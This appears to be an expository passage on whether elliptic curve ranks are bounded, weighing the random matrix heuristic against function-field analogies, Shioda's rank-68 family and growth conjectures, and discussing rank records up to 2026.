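For curves with torsion group ℤ/6 or ℤ/2 × ℤ/4, the known families already reach the model's threshold, and infinitely many curves of rank 6 with either group would contradict the model. In the general case, the known families would have to improve by three ranks to contradict it.

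None of the infinite families listed for the fifteen possible torsion groups exceeds its threshold, which supports the model. The individual records in the table all exceed theirs, by five to eleven ranks. For ℤ/5, Elkies and Klagsbrun's 2020 search found 151 curves of rank 8, all of which must be among the finitely many exceptions allowed under the model.

Even an infinite family of rank 22 might not settle whether ranks have a limit. Park and colleagues say that special families could behave differently for arithmetic reasons, so a defender of the model could treat that family as an exception and apply the model to all other curves. That would keep the idea of a limit but make the prediction harder to test. The family would not prove that ranks are unbounded either, because that would require showing that there are curves beyond every given rank.

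### The case for unbounded ranks

The best argument by analogy that ranks have no limit comes from function fields. The function field 𝔽ₚ(t) consists of fractions whose numerators and denominators are polynomials in t with coefficients modulo a prime p. It resembles the rational numbers in many ways, and theorems often hold for both. Tate and Igor Shafarevich proved in 1967 that elliptic curves over 𝔽ₚ(t) can have arbitrarily high rank, and Douglas Ulmer found further examples in 2002.

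This is awkward for the matrix model, because a direct adaptation of it to 𝔽ₚ(t) gives a threshold of 20 or 21 there too. Poonen (2017), in *Heuristics for the arithmetic of elliptic curves*, answers that the known examples are special because each can be defined over a smaller field inside the original one. Ulmer's curves, for instance, have the form

y² + xy = x³ − tᵈ

The equation contains t only as tᵈ, so the curve is defined over the smaller field 𝔽ₚ(tᵈ), but it gains many points when their coordinates can involve t itself. The rational numbers contain no smaller field, so nothing similar can happen over ℚ.

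The same mechanism produces high ranks over number fields. For every n there is a field of degree 2ⁿ, made by adjoining square roots to ℚ, over which infinitely many elliptic curves have rank at least 2ⁿ. These curves are defined over ℚ, and their additional points over the larger field come from their quadratic twists.

Poonen calls this answer a "rationalization", and it does not cover every exception. Tetsuji Shioda proved that the curve

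y² = x³ + t³⁶⁰ + 1

has rank 68 when the coefficients may be complex numbers. The points need only coefficients from some number field K, so suitable values of t in K give infinitely many curves of rank at least 68 over K. They do not come from a smaller field. The threshold of 21 is therefore wrong for K, and the reason is a special family, which is also how searchers find record curves over ℚ. Nobody has found an infinite family over ℚ that exceeds the threshold, and Park and colleagues still think it plausible that ranks over each fixed number field are bounded.

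Some mathematicians who expect unbounded ranks have also proposed how fast they grow. Mestre proved that the rank is at most a constant times log N, where N is the conductor. Assuming GRH for L(s, E), he improved this to a constant times log N / log log N, and Ulmer conjectured that some curves over ℚ keep pace with that bound. David Farmer, Steven Gonek and Christopher Hughes proposed a slower rate, with the largest ranks growing like

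√(log N × log log N)

This comes to about 47 for the rank-31 curve found with Claude and about 42 for the rank-30 curve that Elkies and Klagsbrun found in 2025. The formula describes a limit as N goes to infinity, so the records neither confirm nor contradict it. For a conductor of 1,000 digits it would allow ranks of about 130, far higher than any found so far.

### Records as evidence

Elkies and Klagsbrun warned in 2020 against reading much into records, including their own, which they called "at best, limited evidence" for unbounded ranks. Their search was vastly larger than earlier ones but improved on any old record by at most one rank, and they thought this might mean that the growth of ranks would eventually "peter out".

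That argument is weaker now. The records for several torsion groups have since risen, and the overall record went from 29 to 32 within two months in 2026. The apparent limit in 2020 was at least partly due to the families and methods then in use. But the faster progress doesn't show that ranks are unbounded, because better searches would also produce a burst of records if the maximum were, say, 35.

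The finders of the new curves have not published an argument for or against a limit, though the pseudonym "ranksunbounded" suggests they think there is none. MathWorld's article, updated after the August discoveries, still describes the question as open, citing the traditional conjecture that ranks have no limit and the matrix heuristic, which suggests they do.
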